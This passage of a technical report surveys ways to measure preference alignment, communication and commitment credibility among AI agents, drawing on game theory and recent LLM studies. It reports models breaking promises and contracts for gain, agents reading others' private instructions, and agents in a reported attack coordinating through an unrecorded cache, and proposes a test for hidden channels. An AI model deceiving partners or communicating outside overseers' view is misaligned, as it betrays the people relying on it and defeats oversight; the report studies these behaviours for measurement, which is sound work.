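The squares of each car's centred payoffs add up to 18.75, so each list has a length of 4.33. Multiplying the two cars' centred payoffs for each outcome and adding the results gives 2.75. The correlation is therefore 2.75/18.75, or about 0.15.

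Each car's list differs from the average by 0.46 in the two outcomes where the cars split up, and not at all in the other two. That is a distance of √(0.46² + 0.46²), or 0.65, so collective alignment is 0.35. Sourbut and colleagues' illustration uses a simpler normalisation based on the highest and lowest payoffs, which gives 1/3. An assessor should state which normalisation they used.

In a zero-sum game, where one party's gain is always the other's loss, the two normalised lists are exact opposites and average to zero. Each party is at a distance of 1 from the average, so collective alignment is 0. If all parties have identical preferences, every list equals the average and collective alignment is 1.

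The collective alignment formula weights parties by strength, so their payoffs must be in comparable units. Multiplying the second car's payoffs by ten does not change its preferences, but it raises collective alignment from 0.35 to 0.78 because the second car now dominates the average. Individual alignment would not change, so applying the individual formula to each pair is safer when nobody can compare the parties' stakes.

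The reading also depends on which outcomes the assessor lists. Suppose the assessor adds a fifth outcome, a collision that gives each car −20. Both cars want to avoid it, so the correlation jumps to 0.96 and collective alignment to 0.86, although the cars compete for the motorway as much as before. Almost any group will seem to agree if the list includes enough outcomes that everyone wants to avoid. Assessors should therefore report the list of outcomes with the reading, and it helps to recalculate the reading without the outcomes that nobody wants.

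### Splitting a game into common interest and conflict

In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) divide a two-player game into a cooperative part and a competitive part that add up to the original game. In the cooperative part, both players get the average of their payoffs. In the competitive part, each player gets half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so this part is zero-sum.

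| Routes (first car, second car) | Payoffs | Cooperative part | Competitive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A, B | 6, 2 | 4, 4 | 2, −2 |
| B, A | 2, 6 | 4, 4 | −2, 2 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, is the best result in the cooperative part plus what each player can secure in the competitive part. For the cars, these are 4 and 0, so the game is worth 4 to each. Both can get 4 if one takes the motorway and pays the other 2.

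The players' bargaining positions are often unequal. In an example from *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), the best joint outcome gives the players 600 and 80, an average of 340. The first player can secure 100 in the competitive part, at the second player's expense, so the values are 440 and 240. To reach these values, the first player would have to pay the second 160.

The value is a poor measure of overlap, because two cars with identical preferences and a best payoff of 4 would also get 4 each. The split between the cooperative and competitive parts is more informative. In the route game, the cooperative part accounts for 57% of the variation in payoffs across the four outcomes, and the competitive part for 43%. When two parties have equally strong preferences, collective alignment is 1 minus the square root of the competitive share, so the 0.35 calculated above restates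 this split and does not mean that the cars share only 35% of their interests.

Kalai and Kalai's theory covers two players who can pay each other in something that both value equally, such as money. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) gives a more general definition of value that matches theirs, the coco value, when there are two players. The coco value also rests on the assumption that the players will make the agreed payment, and whether they can trust each other to do so is a question about commitment rather than goals.

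### Distances between reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives an agent a numerical reward at each step, and the agent learns from these rewards. Researchers often need to know whether two reward functions would lead to the same behaviour. Two functions can favour the same actions even when their step-by-step rewards differ, so normalising them is not enough. For example, a designer might give a robot a point for each metre it moves towards a door and take one away for each metre it moves back. A robot that walks back and forth gains nothing overall. Such adjustments, called potential shaping, leave the best behaviour unchanged in every environment.

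*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that treats reward functions as equal if they always lead to the same optimal policies. Researchers can calculate it without training an agent. The distance also gives an upper bound on regret, or how much an agent loses by optimising one reward function when the other matters. In experiments, the EPIC distance between a learned reward function and the true one predicted how well an agent trained on the learned one would perform, even in unseen environments.

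EPIC does not account for how the environment works, so it may count two reward functions as different because of moves that can never happen. *STARC* (2023) defines a family of distances that account for the environment's rules and track worst-case regret much more closely, but a distance measured in one environment may not hold in another. Both methods need reward functions that someone can write down, so they cannot be applied to most people and are difficult to apply to language models. Neither method accounts for what other agents will do.

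### Getting preferences from people and models

All of these measures need preferences as input. The simplest way to get them is to ask people or models to rate outcomes or rank values. These answers, called stated preferences, may not match what the same person or model does when faced with a choice.

Paired comparisons ask for a choice between two outcomes at a time. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the chance of choosing outcome *i* over outcome *j* is

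σ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ)

where *θ* is an outcome's score and σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. The assessor finds the scores that best fit the choices and uses them as payoffs. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted utilities to language models' choices in a similar way and examined how far different models' utilities converge. Fitted scores have no common unit across parties, so they are enough for individual alignment, but they don't supply the strengths that collective alignment needs.

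The third method is to infer preferences from behaviour, such as purchases or the routes a car takes. This confuses preferences with skill. If a car takes the beach road, the reason may be a preference for the beach or a poor choice of route.

These methods only work if a party has reasonably stable preferences. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested this for twelve models. Each prompt offered two investment portfolios, described by their expected return and standard deviation, and the model had to answer A or B without reasoning first. The researchers showed each pair in both orders so that they could remove any preference for a position. They scored several kinds of consistency from 0 to 1:

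- **Dominance.** Every model scored 1.000 on choosing a portfolio with a better return and less risk.
- **Transitivity.** A model that prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z. Scores ranged from 0.857 to 1.000.
- **Irrelevant alternatives.** Adding a third portfolio that is clearly worse should not change the relative odds of choosing the first two. Scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920.
- **Identical options.** Given two identical portfolios, a model should choose each equally often. Nine of the twelve scored below 0.1.

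Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not. This is a problem for measuring alignment because the formulas use both. Models from different developers also differed in how much they avoided risk, so two agents with the same vague instruction may have different preferences. The study included older models such as GPT-4o and none that reason before answering, so its scores may not apply to current frontier agents.

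Some models may not have a single preference ranking to measure. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models to choose between the items in every possible pair from sets of 50, using four wordings and showing each pair in both orders. One set came from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

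Chawla and colleagues found that random noise around one ranking could not explain such cycles. In most cases, a mixture of several consistent rankings predicted unseen choices at least as well as a single ranking. They caution that correlated errors could produce a similar pattern. If the mixture is real, two models can look similar on average while some of their rankings conflict, and a user who gets one answer will see only one of those rankings.

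The answers a test allows can affect its results as much as the model being tested. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation between its two rankings was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions. When the dilemmas allowed these answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few clear choices remained.

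An assessor should therefore give every party the same outcomes, wording and answer options, and repeat the questions before comparing their answers. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, sets useful minimum standards for consistency. A model must give its most common answer to a repeated question at least 95% of the time on average, and rankings from separate rounds must correlate above 0.8.

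### Why high overlap can still give a poor result

Sourbut and colleagues show that alignment limits the gap between the ideal, where every party gets its favourite outcome, and the best average the group can reach. In the route game, the Euclidean measure caps this gap at 2.83, and the actual gap is 2 (6 minus 4). But alignment does not determine whether the group will reach that best average.

Sourbut and colleagues prove this with the Traveller's Dilemma. In the usual version, an airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner to claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. Both get the lower claim, but the lower claimant gets $2 extra and the higher claimant gets $2 less. If the claims are equal, each owner gets the amount claimed.

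The travellers' payoffs never differ by more than 4, and both do well when both claims are high. The payoffs have a correlation of 0.99 and a collective alignment of 0.92. But if both claim 100, either can get 101 by claiming 99 instead. The same reasoning applies at every step down, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 2, which gives them 2 each instead of the 100 they could have had.

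Raising the maximum claim to 1,000 increases alignment to 0.99, while the equilibrium payoff stays at 2. As the range grows, alignment approaches 1 and the loss approaches everything the travellers could have gained. This happens even if each traveller's agent shares the traveller's goals exactly and never makes a mistake, because the small conflict between the travellers' interests is enough to determine what each one does.

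### When AI systems agree with each other but not with people

AI systems may agree with one another more than with the people they serve. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) gave people and models everyday situations with two possible actions. Even where people were split about evenly, on average more than 83% of the answers from ten models of different families favoured the same action, which about half of the people had not preferred.

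A similar pattern appears in a task that has little to do with goals. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), people and models each picked 14 sentences from a typical document of 70. On average, two readers shared 4.1 of their choices and two models shared 8.7, compared with 2.8 expected by chance. Much of this overlap comes from where the sentences appear in the document. After correcting for position, more capable models still agreed with one another far more than readers did, but their agreement with readers leveled off at about the same level as agreement between two readers.

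People also disagree with each other, so a model can match the majority and still conflict with many users. When Chawla and colleagues analysed human answers to the Moral Machine, they found three rankings of whom to spare. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favoured children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favoured doctors and executives over them. Google's Gemma 4 31B matched the largest ranking fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.68, but had almost no relation to the third, smaller ranking.

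Parties that reach the same verdict for different reasons may disagree in a new case. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that most models came close to the majority of human annotators in their moral judgements but gave different reasons for them.

Not all models agree with one another. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), agreement between pairs of models about which research to pursue ranged from 51% to 80%. All three pairs from the same provider were above the average of 62%. But models from the same developer do not always agree closely. Chawla and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between the Moral Machine rankings of two Gemma models.

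A single figure for the whole group can hide all of this. Suppose nine copies of an agent share one set of preferences, and the person they work for wants exactly the opposite, equally strongly. Collective alignment across all ten is 0.64, even though the person's alignment with each agent is 0. Adding more copies would raise the group's figure. An assessor should therefore report overlap for each pair of parties, as in this table for the route game, where every figure uses the individual formula.

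| Pair | Correlation | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| First car and second car | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| First car and first passenger | −0.16 | 0.24 |
| First car and second passenger | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Second car and first passenger | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Second car and second passenger | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| First passenger and second passenger | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The passengers' goals are closer to each other than their cars' goals are, so some of the conflict on the road comes from the cars rather than their passengers. The first passenger's goals are also closer to the second car's than to their own car's.

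## Measuring communication: how much gets through and how much is used

To take turns on the motorway, each of the two cars in the route game has to know which route the other will take. If the first car sends the message "A", whether this helps depends on four things that people often group together as "bandwidth". The channel rate is how much a sender can transmit, in bits, words or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The delay is how long the receiver waits for the message, which is useless if it arrives after the car has passed the junction. Common ground is a shared understanding of what messages mean, which the cars lack if the second car's map labels the beach road A. Use is whether the receiver acts differently because of the message, so a car that takes the motorway whatever it hears makes no use of the channel.

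An assessor can measure the rate and delay of communication from a log of what each party sent and when the others could first act on it. Measuring common ground requires a test with a known right answer, such as asking the receiver to point out the road that a message refers to. To measure use, the assessor has to run an experiment that changes the message and checks whether the receiver's behaviour depends on it.

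### How many bits a task needs

Cuff, Permuter and Cover (2009), in *Coordination Capacity*, worked out which joint behaviour a given message rate can support. They use "coordination capacity" to mean the full set of possible combinations of message rates and joint behaviour, while this report uses it to mean the share of gains.

In their simplest case, chance gives one party, X, an action. X sends a message at a rate of *R* bits per action, and the other party, Y, then chooses its own. They prove that a pattern of joint behaviour is achievable when

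*R* ≥ *I*(X; Y)

where *I*(X; Y) is the mutual information, or how many bits someone would learn about X's action by seeing Y's.

Suppose there are *k* tasks, X gets one at random, and Y has to pick a different one. An observer who knows neither task has log₂ *k* bits of uncertainty about X's, since all *k* are equally likely. Seeing Y's choice rules out one of them and leaves log₂(*k* − 1) bits. The required rate is the difference, log₂(*k*/(*k* − 1)).

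| Number of tasks | Bits needed to avoid X's task | Bits needed to name X's task | Success with no message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.58 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.014 | 6.64 | 99% |

As the number of tasks grows, naming a task takes more communication, but avoiding it takes less. A team that reports every assignment in full may therefore send far more information than it needs to.

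The fractions of a bit are averages over many assignments. For a single choice among three tasks, X needs a full bit, to say either "I have task 1" or "I don't". To get close to 0.58 bits per assignment, X has to wait for a long list of assignments and describe them all in one message, so a lower rate means a longer delay. The theory also assumes perfect common ground, meaning that both parties have agreed on a code beforehand, and perfect use, meaning that Y always acts on what it receives.

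If the parties can tolerate some clashes, they need fewer bits. With two tasks, the theorem implies that a clash rate of *D* requires 1 − *h*(*D*) bits, where *h*(*D*) = −*D* log₂ *D* − (1 − *D*) log₂(1 − *D*).

| Bits per assignment | Best possible success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 68% |
| 0.25 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 1 | 100% |

The first half bit brings 78% of the possible improvement over silence, and the second half bit brings the rest. A single figure for the rate would hide this, so a curve of joint performance against message budget is more useful. For a real group, the assessor can limit the tokens each member may send, run the same tasks at several limits including zero, and plot the group's score at each. Two groups that score the same with no limit may score very differently with a low one.

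The curve also depends on who can talk to whom. In one example, three parties, X, Y and Z, have to divide three tasks. If X tells Y, who then tells Z, the two links need 1.58 and 0.58 bits, or 2.17 in total. Cuff and colleagues show that 0.89 bits per link, or 1.78 in total, is enough if X instead sends separate messages to Y and Z.

If chance doesn't assign anyone's action, the parties need no messages. They can agree on a rule in advance and, if they want to randomise, use something like a shared time stamp to generate the same random numbers. For example, two cars that have agreed to alternate by date can split up perfectly without exchanging messages. A low volume of messages can therefore be a sign of a good convention rather than poor communication.

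### How fast people and machines can send

People speak English at roughly 150 words a minute and read it at about 240. An ordinary speed for a hosted language model is 100 tokens a second, or about 4,000 words a minute, assuming four characters per token and six per word, including the space. These are round figures, and a model's speed varies with its hardware and load, so an assessor should time the actual system.

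In a group of people and machines, the slowest step is usually a person reading. One minute of a model's output takes a person about 17 minutes to read. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded teams of AI coding agents. On one task, teams of eight sent about 10,500 tokens of direct messages per run, which a supervisor could read in half an hour. The same teams also read about 10.5 million tokens of stored context per run, because each agent re-reads its context on every turn. A person would need almost 500 hours to read that much.

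Some experimental systems pass a model's internal numerical states directly to another model instead of text. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, while a list of 4,000 sixteen-bit numbers takes up 64,000 bits. But task assignment needs one bit or less per decision, which even a slow human conversation can supply. When a group fails at such a task, the cause is more likely to be delay, missing common ground or unused messages than limited capacity.

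### What cheap talk conveys when interests conflict

A receiver may also have good reason to ignore a message. Economists call messages cheap talk when they are free to send and bind nobody. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver needs in order to act. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the messages become more informative as their preferences become more similar.

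For example, suppose a contractor knows how long a job will take, but the client knows only that every figure from 0 to 100 hours is equally likely. The client wants to allot exactly the time needed, while the contractor wants 5 hours more. Each party's loss grows with the square of the difference between the time allotted and the time it wants. If the client believed exact figures, the contractor would add 5 hours to each, so exact figures cannot be credible.

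The client and contractor can sustain at most three messages. The contractor calls a job short if it takes less than about 13 hours, medium if it takes up to 47, and long if it takes more, and the client allots about 7, 30 or 73 hours in response. A contractor with a 13.3-hour job wants 5 extra hours, or 18.3 in total, which is equally far from the first two allotments, so exaggerating brings no benefit. The three messages carry 1.4 bits on average, however fast the channel is. If the contractor wanted only 1 extra hour, the two could sustain seven messages. If the contractor wanted 25 or more, the client could learn nothing from any message.

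A curve measured on tasks with a shared goal will therefore overstate how much the same group can convey when its members' interests conflict. The assessor should measure both cases.

Messages can also change behaviour without conveying much. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open models play ten-round games in pairs, with or without exchanging a one-sentence message before each round. Agents switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Average payoffs were higher with messages in every game.

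The switching rate fell by 45.8 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In standard theory, cheap talk has no role in a single round of that game, but these agents played repeatedly without knowing when the game would end, so cooperation could make sense for them. A game called Harmony is a clearer test because the players have nothing to negotiate. One action always pays more, whatever the other player does. Switching still fell by 43.5 points there. Without messages, both Qwen 2.5 7B agents changed their action after every round in 591 of 600 Harmony games.

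The messages seem to have helped more by steadying erratic players than by informing them. Switching fell by only 14.5 points in Gemma and 8.3 in Falcon, the two models that were steadier to begin with. If a group does better with a communication channel than without one, an assessor can't assume that information made the difference.

### Testing whether anyone listens

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish two conditions for communication. Positive signaling means a message is statistically related to what its sender sees or does, and positive listening means the message changes the receiver's behaviour. They trained agents on simple games with a message channel and found a case of signaling without listening, in which an agent's messages predicted its own next action but had no effect on the other agent. Most measures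 in use at the time could detect only signaling.

One measure of signaling is the mutual information between a message and its sender's next action:

Σ *p*(*a*, *m*) log₂ [*p*(*a*, *m*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*m*))]

Here *p*(*a*, *m*) is how often action *a* follows message *m*, and the sum runs over all pairs. If the first car takes each route half the time and always announces it truthfully, the result is 1 bit. It is still 1 bit if the second car ignores the announcements and always takes the motorway.

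Applying the same formula to one agent's messages and the other's actions can fail to detect any listening. Lowe and colleagues give the example of a game whose payoffs change at random in each round. The sender truthfully announces its action, and the receiver chooses the best reply. The receiver relies on every message, but each of its two actions is the best reply to a given message equally often, so messages and actions look unrelated on average. Lowe and colleagues instead measure the causal influence of communication by changing the message while keeping the situation fixed, and recording how the probabilities of the receiver's actions change.

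Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, adapted these tests to language models that pass internal states to each other. Apart from checking whether the message encodes information about the sender, they compare the receiver's behaviour under different messages:

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The sender's message, or none | Whether having a message changes the receiver's predictions |
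| The sender's message, or its message about another problem | Whether the content changes the predictions, and whether it helps |
| The sender's message, or one that the receiver produces itself with the same computation | Whether a second agent adds anything |

On a set of maths word problems, receiving a message lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 1.00 percentage point. This small change combined two larger effects. A message about a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and replacing it with the right message raised accuracy by 5.17. So the receiver did use the content, but the benefit was slightly smaller than the harm from having a message at all. On a harder set of problems, the right message raised accuracy by 15.00 points, and a message about a different problem still raised it by 8.33. The models are small and the first result rests on 100 problems, so the design matters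 more than the numbers. It works just as well for text. The assessor gives the receiver a real message from another case and checks whether performance drops.

### What Silo-Bench found

*Silo-Bench*, the source of the earlier figures on how performance falls as groups grow, tests communication on 30 computing tasks. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a result from each of the others. In tasks of medium difficulty, agents mostly need information from their neighbours in a chain. In the hardest tasks, such as sorting a list, any agent may need data from any other. A message sent in one round arrives at the start of the next, so an agent that asks a question waits two rounds for the answer.

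The benchmark uses four metrics:

- Success rate is the share of agents that submit the correct answer.
- Partial correctness is the average quality of their answers from 0 to 1. In the easiest tasks it counts answers within a tolerance, in the middle level the share of correct elements, and in the hardest the longest correctly ordered part.
- Token consumption is the number of tokens that all agents together write per round.
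- Communication density is the number of messages divided by *N*(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of agents. A density of 1 means that each agent sends each other agent one message on average.

The experiments combined three models, six group sizes from 2 to 100, and three ways to communicate (direct messages, broadcasts and shared files), totaling 1,620 runs. All agents in a run used the same model. The table gives success and partial correctness in percent.

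| Level | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 62.0 / 88.0 | 27.4 / 56.8 | 20.7 / 44.4 |
| Middle | 35.1 / 59.7 | 14.5 / 35.3 | 2.9 / 11.9 |
| Hardest | 11.7 / 27.9 | 8.8 / 22.7 | 1.0 / 1.5 |

The researchers interpret the gap between partial and full success as failed integration, meaning that agents gathered most of the information but could not combine it into a correct answer. With 50 or more agents on the hardest tasks, the full success rate was zero, while partial correctness was still 8 to 16%.

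The gap suggests that agents fail to integrate information, but it doesn't measure that failure alone. In the easiest tasks, an agent whose answer is slightly off gets partial credit whatever caused the error. The researchers also classified failures from the logs. The most common was submitting too early, which occurred in 37.2% of the classified runs. One agent in a group of 100 answered after contacting only 28 others, so it never had all the information to integrate. Agents settled on different answers in 29.9% of runs. In 28.6%, an agent had received everything and still computed the wrong result, which is the only one of these failures that clearly shows failed integration. The size of the average gap is also uncertain, because DeepSeek's average partial score is about 47% when the published results are grouped by means of communication but about 59% when they are grouped by level.

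Density also needs careful interpretation, because it can fall even when each agent sends slightly more messages. For DeepSeek, it fell from 2.80 with two agents to 0.14 with 100. Multiplying density by the number of pairs and dividing by the number of agents gives about 11 messages per agent in groups of ten and 14 in groups of 100. Density fell because the number of possible partners grew much faster than the number of messages each agent sent. The group's total token use rose about ninetyfold between 2 and 100 agents.

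No single means of communication worked best for all three models. DeepSeek did best with broadcasts (40.4% success, against 31.5% with shared files), while GPT-OSS-120B did best with direct messages (20.3%, against 14.4% with broadcasts). All three are open models from 2025, so current frontier agents may do considerably better.

### Messages and files in coding teams

Agents that write software together can also communicate through the files they share. Destefanis and Aste therefore represent each run as a network whose points are agents and files. Every message, file write and file read is a link, labeled with its time, its size and the number of tokens it used. This lets researchers compare a message to one agent with a file that one agent writes once and many others read later.

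The study recorded 1,902 runs of agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on two kinds of Python task. In the distributed task, each agent has part of a specification and the team has to piece together the whole. In the chained task, each agent builds consecutive steps of a process and has to agree with its neighbours on what passes between them.

In one set of runs on the distributed task, messages rose from 6.1 per run with two agents to 28.5 with four and 71.3 with eight. This growth, close to the square of team size, came from the larger number of pairs. Messages per pair, counting each direction separately, fell from about three to 1.27. Much of the traffic was agents contacting each other for the first time, after which they kept up fewer channels.

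On a longer chained task, the number of messages stopped growing as the team grew from eight agents (47.0 per run) to sixteen (46.8). Messages to a named colleague fell from 34.6 to 12.2, while broadcasts to the whole team rose from 12.3 to 34.0. Each broadcast counts as one message in these totals, even though it goes to every other agent. If a broadcast is counted once for each recipient, the number of messages that agents had to read rose from about 120 to more than 520 per run.

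Shared files saved effort only where agents would otherwise have repeated themselves. Requiring teams of eight to coordinate through files cut the tokens they wrote by about 42% on the distributed task but added about 10% on the chained task, where agents already coordinated mostly through files. Telling one agent that it was the coordinator did not make it a hub for messages or reliably improve success.

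A team can exchange plenty of messages and still lack common ground. In one eight-step calculation, one step required agents to pass on the tax unrounded, and the next required them to round every figure once at the end. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten, because one agent owned both steps. With eight agents, the two steps had different owners, and all ten runs failed at that point. The agents discussed rounding in every one of those runs and sent more messages than the teams of four.

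The volume of traffic is therefore a poor substitute for the curve. Runs with more messages and file writes failed more often, and runs with more reading succeeded more often, but these correlations explained only about a tenth of the variation. Trouble could also cause the extra messages, since a struggling team has more to discuss.

The number of messages also varied a great deal between identical set-ups. Destefanis and Aste collected data on many configurations twice, with the same prompts and model. The two collections agreed closely on the chained task, but in one configuration of the distributed task the average was 31.4 messages per run in one collection and 2.0 in the other. Each point on a curve of performance against message budget therefore needs many runs, preferably from more than one session.

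### Communication outside the record

A log covers only the channels that someone thought to record. In the coding study, some file operations left no trace in the network, and in 129 runs an agent opened another agent's private instructions. The agents behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face organised through a software cache rather than a messaging system. If a group has an unrecorded channel, its curve will show more coordination at a given budget than the recorded messages could support.

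The task-assignment problem can be used to check for an unknown channel. The assessor closes every known channel, then repeatedly assigns X one of two tasks at random and asks Y to pick the other. Shared training or a prior agreement can't help Y, because X's task is chosen at random each time. Without information about X's task, Y will succeed about half the time. A success rate of 79% over many trials would mean that at least a quarter of a bit per assignment was getting through. A rate of 50% would be weaker evidence that there is no channel, because the agents may have one that they did not use during the test.

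## Measuring whether commitments are credible

In the earlier example, the client cannot trust the contractor's exact figures because the contractor can exaggerate without penalty. A commitment is a promise or threat backed by a commitment device, which is anything that prevents or penalizes failure to follow through. A hard device removes options, as when an invading army burns its boats. A soft device leaves the options open but penalizes some of them.

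Dafoe and colleagues distinguish one-sided commitments, which a party can make alone, from mutual ones, which take effect only when everyone consents. Either kind can be unconditional or depend on what others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional promise to cooperate achieves nothing, because the other player still gains by defecting. A promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does solves the dilemma, but it is harder to build because the commitment device has to respond to the other player's choice. One way to build it is to use agents that can read each other's code. Tewolde and colleagues note that one-sided promises to pay the other player for cooperating are not enough.

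Several one-sided conditional promises can add up to a mutual one. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, US states promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national vote once enough other states have made the same promise.

Dafoe and colleagues list four devices that depend on some social infrastructure. The last column adds what an assessor would need to check.

| Device | How it binds | What to check |
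|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Others refuse to deal with a party that broke its word | Whether the party's record follows it to new partners |
| Delegation | A trusted third party makes the decision | Whether the party can overrule the third party |
| Contract | A court or a program imposes the agreed penalty | How often breaches come to light, and whether the party can pay |
| Hardware | A machine runs only the agreed program, or keeps a record that nobody can alter | Who can replace the machine or its program |

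Three quantities together describe how credible a party's commitments are: how often it keeps promises as the gain from breaking them rises, how much its promises change what others do, and how the expected penalty for breaking them compares with the gain. Published experiments have measured parts of each quantity, but using the three together is still a proposal.

### Keeping a promise when breaking it pays

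*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the gain from breaking a promise as the most a party could get by changing its own action, minus what it would get by keeping its word, if everyone else does as they announced. In one of the paper's games, each player has 5 tokens and can put some into a pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. With three players, each contributed token returns 0.5 to the player who contributed it, so breaking a promise to contribute one token gains 0.5, and breaking a promise to contribute all five gains 2.5.

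An assessor can use such a game to plot the keep rate (the share of promises kept) against the gain from breaking a promise. The curve is more useful than an average. One agent may keep 70% of its promises at every level of gain, while another keeps every promise when the gain is small and hardly any when it is large. Both could average 70%, but the second would be a good partner only for small deals. The assessor should also record how often the agent takes the same action without having promised anything. If it contributes everything 90% of the time anyway and 92% of the time after a promise, promising has hardly changed its behavior.

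Shi and colleagues gave nine models the rules of six one-shot games, told each model what it and the others had publicly announced, and asked for its actual choice. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers assigned the announcements, so these figures may not apply to promises that a model makes itself.

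Some of these breaches did no harm. In a game called Weakest Link, each player earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice their own effort. A player who announced 5 when someone else announced 3 would earn −1 by keeping the promise and 3 by lowering their effort to 3, and nobody else would lose anything. On average, models broke their word 72.9% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would hurt the group. Shi and colleagues sort breaches by who benefits rather than by the size of the gain, so their results do not yet fully show how the breach rate changes with that size.

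In *When Agents Lie*, a second study by the same team (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models made their own promises. Groups of five agents played the six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. The rate of broken promises depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its promises in Weakest Link but 61.9% in a game where someone has to volunteer to bear a cost for the group. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7%. In the games with the most broken promises, over 90% of the breaches already appeared in the private plan, although a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the choice. How often a model keeps its promises on one kind of task is therefore a poor predictor of how often it will keep them on another.

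Longer agreements give parties more chances to break their word. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated catering contract with 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. Nothing enforced the contract. Each model played against software that kept to the terms until it detected a breach.

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol complied on 83% of its turns but broke the contract in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment once all the food had arrived. As suppliers, Gemini 3.6 Flash broke 16% of contracts, GPT-5.6 Sol 29% and Claude Opus 5 42%. A program that always tried to comply failed to fulfill about 3% of contracts, because ingredients could spoil or go missing. Difficulty does not explain the gap between the models and the program, since models broke contracts about as often when the terms were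 easy to meet as when they were hard.

All three studies instructed the models to maximise their own payoff, which partly explains the results. When Sajja and colleagues told models not to breach first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, breach rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models also earned less, because much of their advantage over the compliant program had come from breaking contracts.

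### Whether others act on the promise

A promise cannot help a group coordinate if nobody acts on it, no matter how reliably its maker keeps it. To measure a promise's effect, the assessor can keep the situation fixed, change only the promise, and compare how often the other party cooperates, as described earlier for messages. If the other party cooperates 80% of the time after a promise and 30% of the time without one, the promise raises cooperation by 50 percentage points.

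In their repeated games, Shi and colleagues use a simpler measure called announcement compliance, which records whether one agent's action is consistent with another's announcement. Compliance can be high even when announcements have no influence, since two agents may announce and do the same thing for separate reasons. The experimental comparison avoids this problem.

Promises should strongly influence a player's choices only if they are likely to be kept. In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag is the better bet only if the partner is more than 55% likely to join in. A player should therefore act on a promise its partner keeps 60% of the time and ignore one its partner keeps half the time.

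Llama-4-Maverick seems to have relied too much on other agents' promises. In the Diner's Dilemma, one of the repeated games, five diners split a bill equally. Everyone gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but a diner who switches to the expensive dish gains 3.8 whatever the others order, because the others pay most of the extra cost. When four GPT-5.2 agents announced that they would order the cheap dish, a single Llama agent playing with them tended to order it, but they ordered the expensive one. The Llama agent earned 0.82 per round on average, while the GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. The gap lasted all ten rounds and was larger when the Llama agent announced last, after everyone else had made their promises.

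An assessor should therefore measure the effect of promises for each pair of models, in both directions. A group average would not show that only one member acts on promises.

### The penalty and the temptation

The third quantity can be calculated before anyone makes a promise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the temptation is the 0.5 that a player gains by defecting, whatever the other player does. If *F* is the fine and *p* is the chance of being caught, a fine deters a player who cares only about the expected payoff when

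*p* × *F* > 0.5

A fine of 2 therefore works only if more than a quarter of breaches are detected. A fine of 0.6 would need a detection rate above 83%, and a fine of 10 would need a rate above 5%. Dividing the expected penalty by the temptation gives a ratio that an assessor can compare across settings, where a ratio above 1 means that keeping the promise is the better choice.

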